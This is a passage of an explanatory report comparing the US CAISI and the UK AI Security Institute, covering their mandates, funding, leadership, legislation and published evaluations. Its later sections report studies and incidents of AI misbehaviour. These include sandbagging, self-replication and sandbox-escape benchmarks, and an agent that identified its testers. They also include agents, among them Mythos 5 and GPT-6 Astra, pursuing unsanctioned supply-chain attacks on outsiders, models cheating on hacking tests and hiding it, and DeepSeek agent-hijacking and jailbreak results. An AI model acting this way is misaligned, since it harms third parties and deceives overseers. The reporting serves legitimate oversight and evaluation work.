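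If Biderman was right, the new wording is better evidence of what NIST believed the administration wanted than of what the agency's scientists intended to do. WIRED was unsure whether anyone in the White House had taken part, and whether the wording would affect most researchers' work. Whitford (2025) supports the main point in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reporting in April that Trump's directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, at an agency that had long guarded its reputation for being apolitical.

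Outsiders could hardly check the practical effect because NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In May 2026, NIST renamed the group from the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. The roughly 280 existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

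The new programme dropped less of the earlier work than the 2025 wording suggested. Of the six task groups that NIST listed, one would help to develop tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, and another would restart earlier work on chemical and biological security. A third, with "Bias Effects" in its name, would cover misinformation, although its purpose was to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. NIST was still interested in models that produce false or skewed output, but it now justified the work by its value to the government as a user.

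### What the AI Action Plan gave CAISI

Lutnick's six tasks stood alone for seven weeks. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommendations to federal agencies. In the text that AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces (AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies), the administration named CAISI in 16 different recommendations, one of which it printed twice. They fall into five groups:

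- **Testing frontier models.** CAISI would lead evaluations for national security risks, together with the developers and with agencies that know about cyber-attacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It would help to keep such tests up to date and to recruit leading researchers.
- **Foreign AI.** Lutnick's tasks on adversaries' systems returned almost word for word. CAISI would also test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and help to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects.
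- **Protecting American AI.** It would help developers to guard their work against hackers and insiders, and help to write standards for high-security data centres.
- **Help for other agencies.** It would publish guidance so that agencies could run their own evaluations, convene them and researchers at least twice a year, and contribute to an AI assurance standard for the intelligence services. Its advice would also feed into a new centre for sharing threat information and into plans for responding when AI systems fail.
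- **Research.** It would work with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, on a programme in interpretability, AI control and robustness, and help to organise a hackathon in which academics probe AI systems for weaknesses.

The research programme comes closest to addressing loss of control. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Safety researchers use "AI control" for methods that keep a system from doing damage even if it is working against its operators. The administration didn't define "AI control" and may have meant something more ordinary. It acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that their behaviour is therefore hard to predict. It wanted better methods because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, "where lives are at stake".

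Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI oversight, described this research as central to the plan. That is generous, since only three of the plan's many recommendations cover it, but the research would serve a safety agenda whatever the motive for funding it. The administration also promised in the plan's introduction to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" (reprinted with staff comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by CNAS, a Washington think tank). That is broader than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" and close to the UK institute's old mission of minimising surprise. But the plan doesn't assign this monitoring to CAISI, and it never mentions loss of control.

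The administration argued that American models should be tested because they are ahead, and that the risks they present now are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. Even the tasks most like the old institute's work therefore have a competitive rationale, though the tests would be the same without it.

The plan gave CAISI almost no work on societal harms. The administration told NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, which the institute had been founded to make concrete. It also asked NIST, rather than CAISI specifically, to consider a guideline on detecting deepfakes in legal evidence. It told CAISI to look for political slant in Chinese models, which Michael Depp of CNAS called "a great first step". His colleague Caleb Withers, writing about the plan's separate demand that the government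 buy only unbiased American models, warned that what counts as bias can depend on who is judging. The same problem applies to scoring Chinese models for "talking points", although outright refusals to discuss a subject are easy to record.

The plan also did not include opposing foreign rules among the tasks it assigned to CAISI by name. The administration gave the State and Commerce departments the job of promoting its approach in international bodies. CAISI is part of Commerce, so Lutnick's instruction still stood, but the main responsibility now lay with professional advocates, which suits a testing body better.

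All of this was advice, and the administration described its aim as articulating "policy recommendations". Writing for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2025) noted in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* that the recommendations' value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did, but he was particularly keen on the section about testing frontier models. CAISI treated the recommendations as instructions. In a later call for experts, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, it asked for help to "deliver on America's AI Action Plan".

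### The same mission, or new priorities

Reactions to Lutnick's statement differed on whether the institute had kept its purpose. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to CAISI's work on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from domestic and foreign models. He credited the administration with understanding that innovation and security "must go hand in hand".

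The day after the announcement, Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School wrote that the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation (Carvao, 2025). He found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick had promised both to free innovators from standards set in the name of national security and to hold their systems to national security standards. A month later, Carvao (2025) called the renaming a pivot from a vision of long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to one that placed innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

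Carson's case rests on CAISI's day-to-day work, which would still include signing agreements with developers, testing their models, writing voluntary guidance and working with the security agencies. The Action Plan strengthened his case by giving CAISI the lead on frontier testing and a part in the control research. But he didn't mention that CAISI was also meant to oppose foreign regulation and seek US dominance in standards, and he used the word "security" where the institute had used "safety". He also had a reason to be diplomatic, because in the same statement he urged lawmakers to give CAISI enough resources and authority, which is easier to ask of Republicans if the body is theirs.

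Carvao explains those omissions better, and the wording of the partner agreement also supports his account. But he overstates both the old institute's focus on long-term risk and the new one's focus on speed. The old institute's founding tasks had little to do with long-term risk and leaned towards discrimination, watermarks and transparency, while its joint tests with the UK mostly concerned misuse. An administration that cared about speed above all would have had no reason to keep a testing body, let alone to list biological and chemical weapons among its subjects. MeriTalk, a trade publication, took a middle view, that Lutnick would emphasise innovation without abandoning safety concerns.

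Carson and Carvao were mostly describing different things. The methods continued, as Carson said, but the official reasons for using them changed, as Carvao said. The continuity in methods probably mattered more to a company submitting a model to CAISI in the summer of 2025. The change of purpose was decisive for questions that did not serve security or competition, such as whether a model treats poor applicants unfairly, because nobody at CAISI now had the job of asking them.

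### The US change beside the British one

The US texts changed more than the UK ones. Kyle dropped bias as a subject and added a team on criminal misuse. Lutnick added three tasks with no equivalent in the 2024 vision, narrowed two existing ones, and left out loss of control, which Kyle had kept. Two of the new tasks, measuring the competition and resisting foreign rules, are plainly about competitiveness, and the UK institute has no similar tasks.

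Both governments moved away from bias and discrimination. Kyle publicly excluded bias and drew criticism for it, while Lutnick did not mention it, and the details came out through the partner agreement and the Action Plan. The US was more explicit about misinformation, with the White House telling NIST to remove the word from its framework. Kyle's texts never mention the subject, although Fortune wrote that the UK had also explicitly given up work on AI-driven disinformation.

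The American change is very large compared with the tasks of November 2023, but smaller compared with the institute's actual work at the end of 2024. Most of the difference from that later work is in the international tasks and the loss of the word "safety".

In the autumn of 2026 the US government renamed CAISI without changing its mandate. In late September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the new term better captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. By 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

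NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists the same six tasks that Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" for "AI" throughout. The only other edits concern NIST's internal organisation, with "NIST staff" replacing the Information Technology Laboratory. CAISSI must still focus on "demonstrable risks", which fits oddly with its name because researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. Trump's order gives the new term the same legal scope as the old one for now, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Trump also asked officials to develop a possible new definition within 60 days, and a narrower one could reduce what the six tasks cover even if their wording stayed the same.

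## Money, staff, leadership and legal footing

Lutnick's six tasks and the Action Plan's 16 recommendations gave CAISI a lot of work, but Congress gave it little money. Lawmakers appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The UK institute has several times as much, though journalists disagree about how many times, mostly because their figures count different things.

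### What the published figures count

In its spending plan, DSIT allocated £66 million to the UK institute for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The government announced the £240 million total for those four years in its June 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets several years ahead.

Mint wrote in 2026 that the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million. Both figures are correct, but the £240 million covers four years, and the £66 million was the budget for the year before that period began. The planned budget for 2026/27 is £60 million.

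The largest figure for the government's backing, £360 million, is the hardest to trace. It comes from a New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express, that did not break it down. DSIT's allocations from 2025/26 to 2029/30 total £306 million. The other £54 million may be what the government spent on the institute before April 2025, in which case annual funding rose from roughly £38 million to at least £60 million at about the time of the renaming. But this is a guess about how the newspaper calculated its total, and it deserves little weight.

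The US figures of $10 million and $15 million differ because the higher one includes loan money. CAISI has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. It is splitting the loan across two years, so Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of it to the appropriation. CAISI can spend that money now, but agencies normally have to repay such loans, so it isn't equivalent to a British grant.

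The New York Times converted pounds at about $1.33, which makes £60 million about $80 million and £66 million about $88 million. The possible comparisons are:

| UK budget year | UK budget in dollars | Against $10 million from Congress | Against $15 million with the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $88 million | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 2026/27 | $80 million | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |

These ratios explain why the press accounts differ. Transformer's "almost six times" matches the older British budget divided by the American total with the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the American budget as about one-eighth of the British one, which matches the newer British budget and the American total without the loan. The American fiscal year overlaps half of each British one, so the fairest summary is that the UK institute had a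 little over eight times what Congress appropriated and between five and six times what CAISI could spend with the loan.

These figures don't show whether the renamings brought more or less money. DSIT's series starts with the first financial year after the British renaming, and the $10 million was for the first full fiscal year after the American one.

The later British figures show that the government has protected the institute but not made it a growing priority. The institute's budget falls by 9% after 2025/26 and then stays flat in cash, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. Over the same period, DSIT expects its total research budget to grow in real terms, and the annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious long-term science, will rise from £220 million to £400 million.

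### What money can show about purpose

DSIT gives the UK institute a single line in its budget, with no breakdown by subject. That line can show how much the government is willing to pay for testing frontier AI, but not which harms the testers look for. If the institute moved £10 million from research on loss of control to research on fraud, the line would not change.

Budget headings are not much better as evidence. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the £240 million was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the British programme for spreading the use of AI. DSIT also listed the same money as research spending, alongside the Met Office and the national academies, so its inclusion in the plan is weak evidence that ministers now saw the institute as a tool for growth. Departments often count money under more than one heading because it makes each programme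 look bigger.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the main House bill on CAISI, said that the centre would have too many responsibilities even with $20 million a year. With less than that, CAISI could not do everything Lutnick and the White House had asked of it, and its staff had to choose among these tasks. The administration therefore put little money into the new work on competition and foreign rules, although the official texts gave it prominence. ABC News reported that OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money.

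Budgets also leave out borrowed resources. CAISI can call on evaluators from other agencies, and in October 2026 it published guidance with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers AI agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take and that break their operators' controls. This subject is close to loss-of-control risk, which Lutnick had left out of his six tasks, and could not have been predicted from a $10 million appropriation.

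### Staff

The UK institute has roughly 100 employees, according to the New York Times. They come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and include former weapons inspectors and public health researchers. Transformer wrote that the institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which implies that CAISI had about 30 people at most. By these rough numbers, the UK institute also has more money per employee, about $800,000 compared with perhaps $500,000 at CAISI.

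Salaries cannot account for most of the British institute's budget. Pay below the senior leaders is capped at £145,000 a year, and a hundred people at that level would cost £14.5 million before pensions and payroll taxes, about a quarter of the annual budget. The rest presumably goes on computing, outside research and contractors. The cap still makes recruitment harder, because some staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join. The institute therefore depends on people who believe in its work and might leave if they thought ministers had changed its purpose.

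The evidence on staff losses at the US institute in early 2025 is thin. When Lutnick renamed the institute, CIO Dive noted that proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff had raised concerns about NIST's capacity. Those concerns covered the whole agency, so they are weak evidence of how many people the institute itself lost. ABC News also mentions departures from the centre, but gives no number.

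In the summer of 2026, Transformer described CAISI's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who had led work on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend) at OpenAI. The centre had therefore kept that post for at least a year after Lutnick took "safety" out of its name. This suggests that the staff's work changed less than the official texts did, though one senior job is modest evidence.

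### Directors in Washington

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, left in February 2025, shortly after Trump took office and four months before the renaming. In April 2026, the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its head, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

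Chris Fall, whose career had been in government science, replaced Burns. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists posts at the Office of Naval Research, the White House science office and the Department of Energy, where he ran the Office of Science. He had then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, and had advised the deputy commerce secretary. He was better qualified to run a laboratory than to judge a frontier model himself, which is normal for the head of a federal science office.

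Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim. That may be true, but NIST had called him simply the CAISI director when it announced new testing agreements in May. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. On 8 November, when ABC News published its report, the centre still had no permanent director, and Raman was doing both jobs.

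The White House had meanwhile taken a larger part in running the centre. CNA summarised a report by The Information that in about April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to manage the centre with him: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The White House removed Burns that same month. By October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

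ABC News described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's staff had to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The two accounts differ in detail, but they come from different sources and both describe the White House taking over supervision.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the change might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Transformer reported that the centre had little influence inside NIST, and officials near the president are more likely to be heard. But Kratsios and Cairncross also work for a president who wants the US to lead in AI, so they would have a reason to withhold a test result that was bad for an American company. NIST, which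 depends on outside trust in its measurements, has some protection from that pressure.

### Leadership in London

As of mid-2026, the UK institute also had no permanent director. Adam Beaumont became interim director in September 2025, seven months after the renaming. He had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's intelligence, security and cyber agency.

The appointment fits the new name, but it does not prove that the intelligence agencies had taken over the institute. The Sunak government had wanted intelligence expertise there from the start, and someone who led AI work at GCHQ would have been a plausible director of the AI Safety Institute too. Beaumont told the New York Times that AI's imitation of human behaviour was a major fear, and the newspaper linked this to the institute's finding that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. That concern is closer to the societal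 harms in the institute's 2023 remit than to ordinary intelligence work.

Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Ian Hogarth, its chair and a technology investor, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest, and kept his post. The US had also chosen someone with ties to Anthropic, Burns, but the White House removed him.

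In July 2026, after Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, the new government broke up parts of DSIT. Ruth Anderson, a junior minister, said the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Public research funding went to a new department for business and trade. The move took the institute out of the ministry that had signed the 2025 agreement with Anthropic, which weakens one of the conflicts of interest in that deal. It also brought the institute closer to the prime minister, as CAISI was moving closer to the president. A British minister announced the institute's move, while the American public learned of CAISI's from unnamed officials.

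### Two bodies without a law

No statute created either body, and none of the renamings, including a second American one in autumn 2026, needed a legislative vote. In 2025 the UK institute was a directorate, an ordinary division of a ministry, and Kyle could rename it by announcing the change. NIST told its advisory committee that Lutnick had acted "under the direction of President Trump" when he renamed the US institute.

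This largely explains the speed of the changes. A minister who wants to drop bias from the work of a statutory regulator usually has to amend an act of parliament, which gives opponents time to object. Kyle and Lutnick each needed only to make a statement. Because of the same weakness, a future minister could put bias back just as quickly.

British ministers did not commit to giving the institute legal powers when asked about it in Parliament in 2025. In July an MP asked whether the government would give it statutory powers. Feryal Clark, Kyle's junior minister, replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that existing expert regulators were best placed to do it. In October a peer asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, said it was committed to rigorous research into the most serious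 emerging risks, including "risks from autonomous systems". This confirms that loss of control was still in the mandate eight months after the renaming. But she was describing a research body, and in 2026 the institute still had no regulatory power.

### The testing agreements of May 2026

Without a law, CAISI can test models only if companies agree. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. According to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026), the new agreements let government evaluators examine models before release, test them again afterwards and work in classified settings. Experts from several agencies could also take part through the testing taskforce that Raimondo announced in November 2024.

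NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships with companies, which it had renegotiated to match Lutnick's directions and the AI Action Plan. The new agreements' stated subject was national security, whereas the 2024 agreements had covered research on evaluating and reducing risks in general.

The technical access seems to have been good. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them of unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Refusals can obscure what a model is able to do, and removing them lets testers measure the abilities that would be available to someone who stole the model or found a good jailbreak.

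Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three agreements and gave no explanation. The removal did not necessarily end the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in the summer that CAISI was still testing frontier models. But the agreements were voluntary, and public notice was one of the few things that held companies to them. CAISI also stopped publishing assessments in June, which left outsiders with even less information.

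### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers from both parties have tried to give the centre a legal basis. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, Todd Young, John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would write CAISI into law and require NIST to develop red-teaming, standards for detecting and watermarking synthetic content, and safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. It would also order a review of federal regulations that may hinder AI innovation, and set up standards coalitions with allies, excluding China unless it met trade conditions.

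The senators proposed to restore some of what NIST had dropped in 2025, such as the work on marking AI-generated content, and also to put competitiveness into law. Cantwell, a Democrat, said the bill would help the US to lead in innovation and competitiveness "for decades to come". Both parties therefore accept that the centre should serve national competition, and the bill's sponsors did not treat that aim as incompatible with testing for dangerous abilities.

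Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act is narrower. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The full amount would be twice CAISI's 2026 appropriation and about a quarter of the British institute's budget.

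Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which is more than the UK spends. He withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. According to Transformer, he also did so because House rules stopped members from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

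The $100 million had come from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license independent organisations to audit AI models. Companies would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its advice. The draft would also override many state AI laws, which Transformer judged had left it almost no chance in the current Congress.

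Some members of the House committee have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State departments. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with finding fault in American products. The June bill provides only for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST.

A law would protect the centre from a president who wanted to close it. Obernolte's bill would also make the centre's current direction harder to reverse, because it would put "security" and "innovation" in the centre's statutory name and largely let it continue its current work. The Senate bill comes closer to restoring the broad safety agenda of 2023, but only in some of its provisions.

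None of the bills had written the centre into law by the November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats new majorities, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, as Cantwell's earlier version did after clearing a Senate committee in 2024. The unanimous House vote suggests that the change of majority won't by itself end support for the idea. Democrats may want more money and more independence from the White House than Republicans offered in June, but Trump would still have to sign the bill unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

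## What the institutes tested and published before and after

An institute's publications partly show which harms it studies. The UK institute (AISI) lists 97 blog posts from February 2024 to October 2026, of which it published 25 before its renaming on 14 February 2025 and 72 after. NIST's list of news from its AI centre is shorter, with 21 undated entries in June 2026. Ten seem to be older than the US renaming and eleven newer.

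### Sorting the outputs

Each output in the count below has one category, based on its title and one-line summary. The misuse category includes work on safeguards against misuse, loss of control includes methods for overseeing and correcting models, and societal harms includes effects on people's beliefs. Standards and adoption covers guidance for others to follow and work that helps people use AI.

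If a summary names a harm, the post goes in the category for that harm, even if it is mostly about a test method. The exception is an assessment of a particular foreign model, which goes under foreign model assessments whatever the tests measured. Statistical methods, software tools, partnerships and progress reports go in the last row. AISI similarly separates work on specific dangers from "domain agnostic" work in its own risk research.

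NIST's list omits a December 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking and ends before the summer of 2026. The last column therefore adds six outputs: that evaluation, two later evaluations of Chinese models, two posts from NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, and the October 2026 guidance on incidents during AI training.

| Category | UK before | UK after | US before | US after, NIST's list | US after, with six more |
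|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 5 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Societal harms | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standards and adoption | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Foreign models | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Methods, partnerships, general | 14 | 25 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 72 | 10 | 11 | 17 |

Some of this work could be classified differently. The joint tests of Claude and o1 in 2024 and a British testing update from May that year covered several subjects, but mostly hacking and biology, so they count as misuse. British-funded interviews by the research group Epoch AI about automating AI research count under loss of control because the UK's founding paper put that subject there. Both institutes also wrote about models that cheat on tests, which goes against the testers' intentions but is also an ordinary measurement problem.

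A British comparison of open and closed models on hacking counts as misuse, although the open models it names are Chinese. A pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity counts as adoption, but someone worried about jobs might call it research on societal effects. One undated American entry on AI agents could be from before or after the renaming, and the table puts it before. The two older American entries under standards are draft guidance for developers on risk, so they concern safety more than the newer entries in that row do.

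The share of the British institute's posts about loss of control rose from 8% to 25%. Without the doubtful cases, which are the interviews, the cheating post and a post on what agents can discover about their test environment, it would still have risen from 1 of 25 posts (4%) to 16 of 72 (22%). Reporters had inferred the opposite from DSIT's February 2025 press release.

The renaming probably didn't cause the rise. Before the change, the institute mostly posted announcements and progress reports, and in August 2024 it said it was planning projects on loss of control and autonomy. Models also became much better at acting as agents, which gave researchers more misbehaviour to study. But ministers evidently let the work grow under the new name.

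### Loss of control in the British work

The institute's first post after the renaming, on 11 March 2025, was about technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. It published its research agenda in May. According to UKAuthority, the agenda's priorities included cyber-attacks, keeping AI under human control, preventing societal disruption and studying AI's influence on opinions. The institute also wanted to do more to develop solutions, including better safeguards.

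In spring 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model has the abilities it would need to copy itself without help. Later that year it ran an auditing game to compare ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. It tested Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Opus 4.5 for signs of misalignment, and in 2026 it examined whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research.

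The institute also funded research on the subject. In February 2026 its Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants, and new partners brought total funding to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per grant if the whole sum goes to them. Partners provide some of this money, so it doesn't all come from the institute's £60 million annual budget. The programme is among the best evidence that the institute's interest in loss of control went beyond Kyle's speeches, because grants on that scale are harder to produce for show than a blog post.

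In another experiment, in April 2026, the institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the first round of countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A month earlier, the institute had published a benchmark for testing whether agents can break out of sandboxes.

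In July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute itself disclosed the incident and announced changes to the security of its tests on 1 October. Three weeks later it published an analysis of why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software or services that other people rely on).

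The institute had set out to measure misuse, but it found something closer to loss of control, since nobody had asked for the attack on outsiders. The attack also meant that the institute's own containment had failed. A body that wanted only to promote AI would have had good reason not to disclose the incident.

On 28 September AISI reported a follow-up test, run entirely in simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off for the test, so the rates do not describe the product customers use.

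The July post on cheating is harder to interpret, because both institutes had a reason to investigate cheating whatever they thought about loss of control. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The institute gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic "capture the flag" exercises, hacking puzzles that award points for breaking into a practice system. According to CyberScoop, it concluded that "every model we have tested for this behavior attempted to cheat." The models often didn't admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often gave no sign of it. CAISI had run into the same problem, and NIST describes a tool that the centre built to search its old test records for cheating.

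### Hacking, crime and the Mythos Preview tests

The share of the institute's posts about misuse also grew, from 20% to 25%, and most of these posts concerned hacking. In the spring of 2026 AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model. The institute found continued improvement in capture-the-flag exercises and a "significant improvement" in simulated attacks that take many steps. A few weeks later it tested GPT-5.5, which was the second model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish, presumably after Mythos Preview.

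One of the simulations is called "The Last Ones". UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through it. By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished it, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders, a model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a working attack path. A high score therefore suggests that a model could attack a small, weakly defended organisation, but not that it could defeat a well-guarded one.

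CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for Mythos Preview and two rivals, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all run with their extra filters off. On a test of building working attacks from known flaws in browser software, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%. On a large set of capture-the-flag problems, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 71% to 66%. Mythos Preview's clearest lead was therefore in building attacks, the more dangerous skill.

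By comparison, o1 solved 36% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in the UK institute's joint test of late 2024. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but models' growing ability explains much of the growth in publications, which would have happened without the renaming.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 used two years of the institute's evaluations to describe how AI was developing. By then the institute had published results for only a few named models, so the report drew on many tests the public hadn't seen. The report partly eases the worry about Kyle's instruction to share some results only with allies. In 2026 the institute published cyber results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, so the instruction can't have applied to all results.

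Three of the 72 posts in the list deal directly with the work of the new criminal misuse team. They cover future crimes, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and measuring how AI helps with fraud and cybercrime. The institute had published nothing similar before the renaming. Three posts is a small share given how much Kyle had emphasised the team, although work with the police and the Home Office may not be suited to blog posts.

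### Societal harms without bias

Societal harms made up 8% of the British posts both before and after the renaming. The institute kept working on disinformation, although Kyle's texts had left it unclear whether it would. In September 2025 AISI published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and in December the journal *Science* published its large study of how AI persuades people. The institute also continued a grant programme on the wider social effects of AI, which it had opened in October 2024, and named 20 recipients in April 2025.

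In 2026 it published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and found that this varied with how the question was phrased. It also built a test in five languages of whether AI systems admit to being AI. These were its only two posts on societal harms among the 41 it published that year, compared with four of the 31 between the renaming and the end of 2025, though the numbers are too small to establish a decline.

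None of the 72 posts or the 25 earlier ones mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. This supports the DSIT spokesperson's claim that bias had never been a priority, at least judging by publications.

### CAISI's assessments of Chinese models

The US institute's publications changed much more than the UK institute's. Before the renaming, the US institute published two tests, both of American models. Every model assessment it has published since, as CAISI, has been of Chinese models, with American models as the comparison.

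NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the first of these, published on 30 September 2025. The evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. One American model also cost 35% less on average for work of similar quality.

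DeepSeek's security results were worse. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an agent reads. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and ran malicious software. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

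CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for American models. The difference in English was therefore only a few percentage points.

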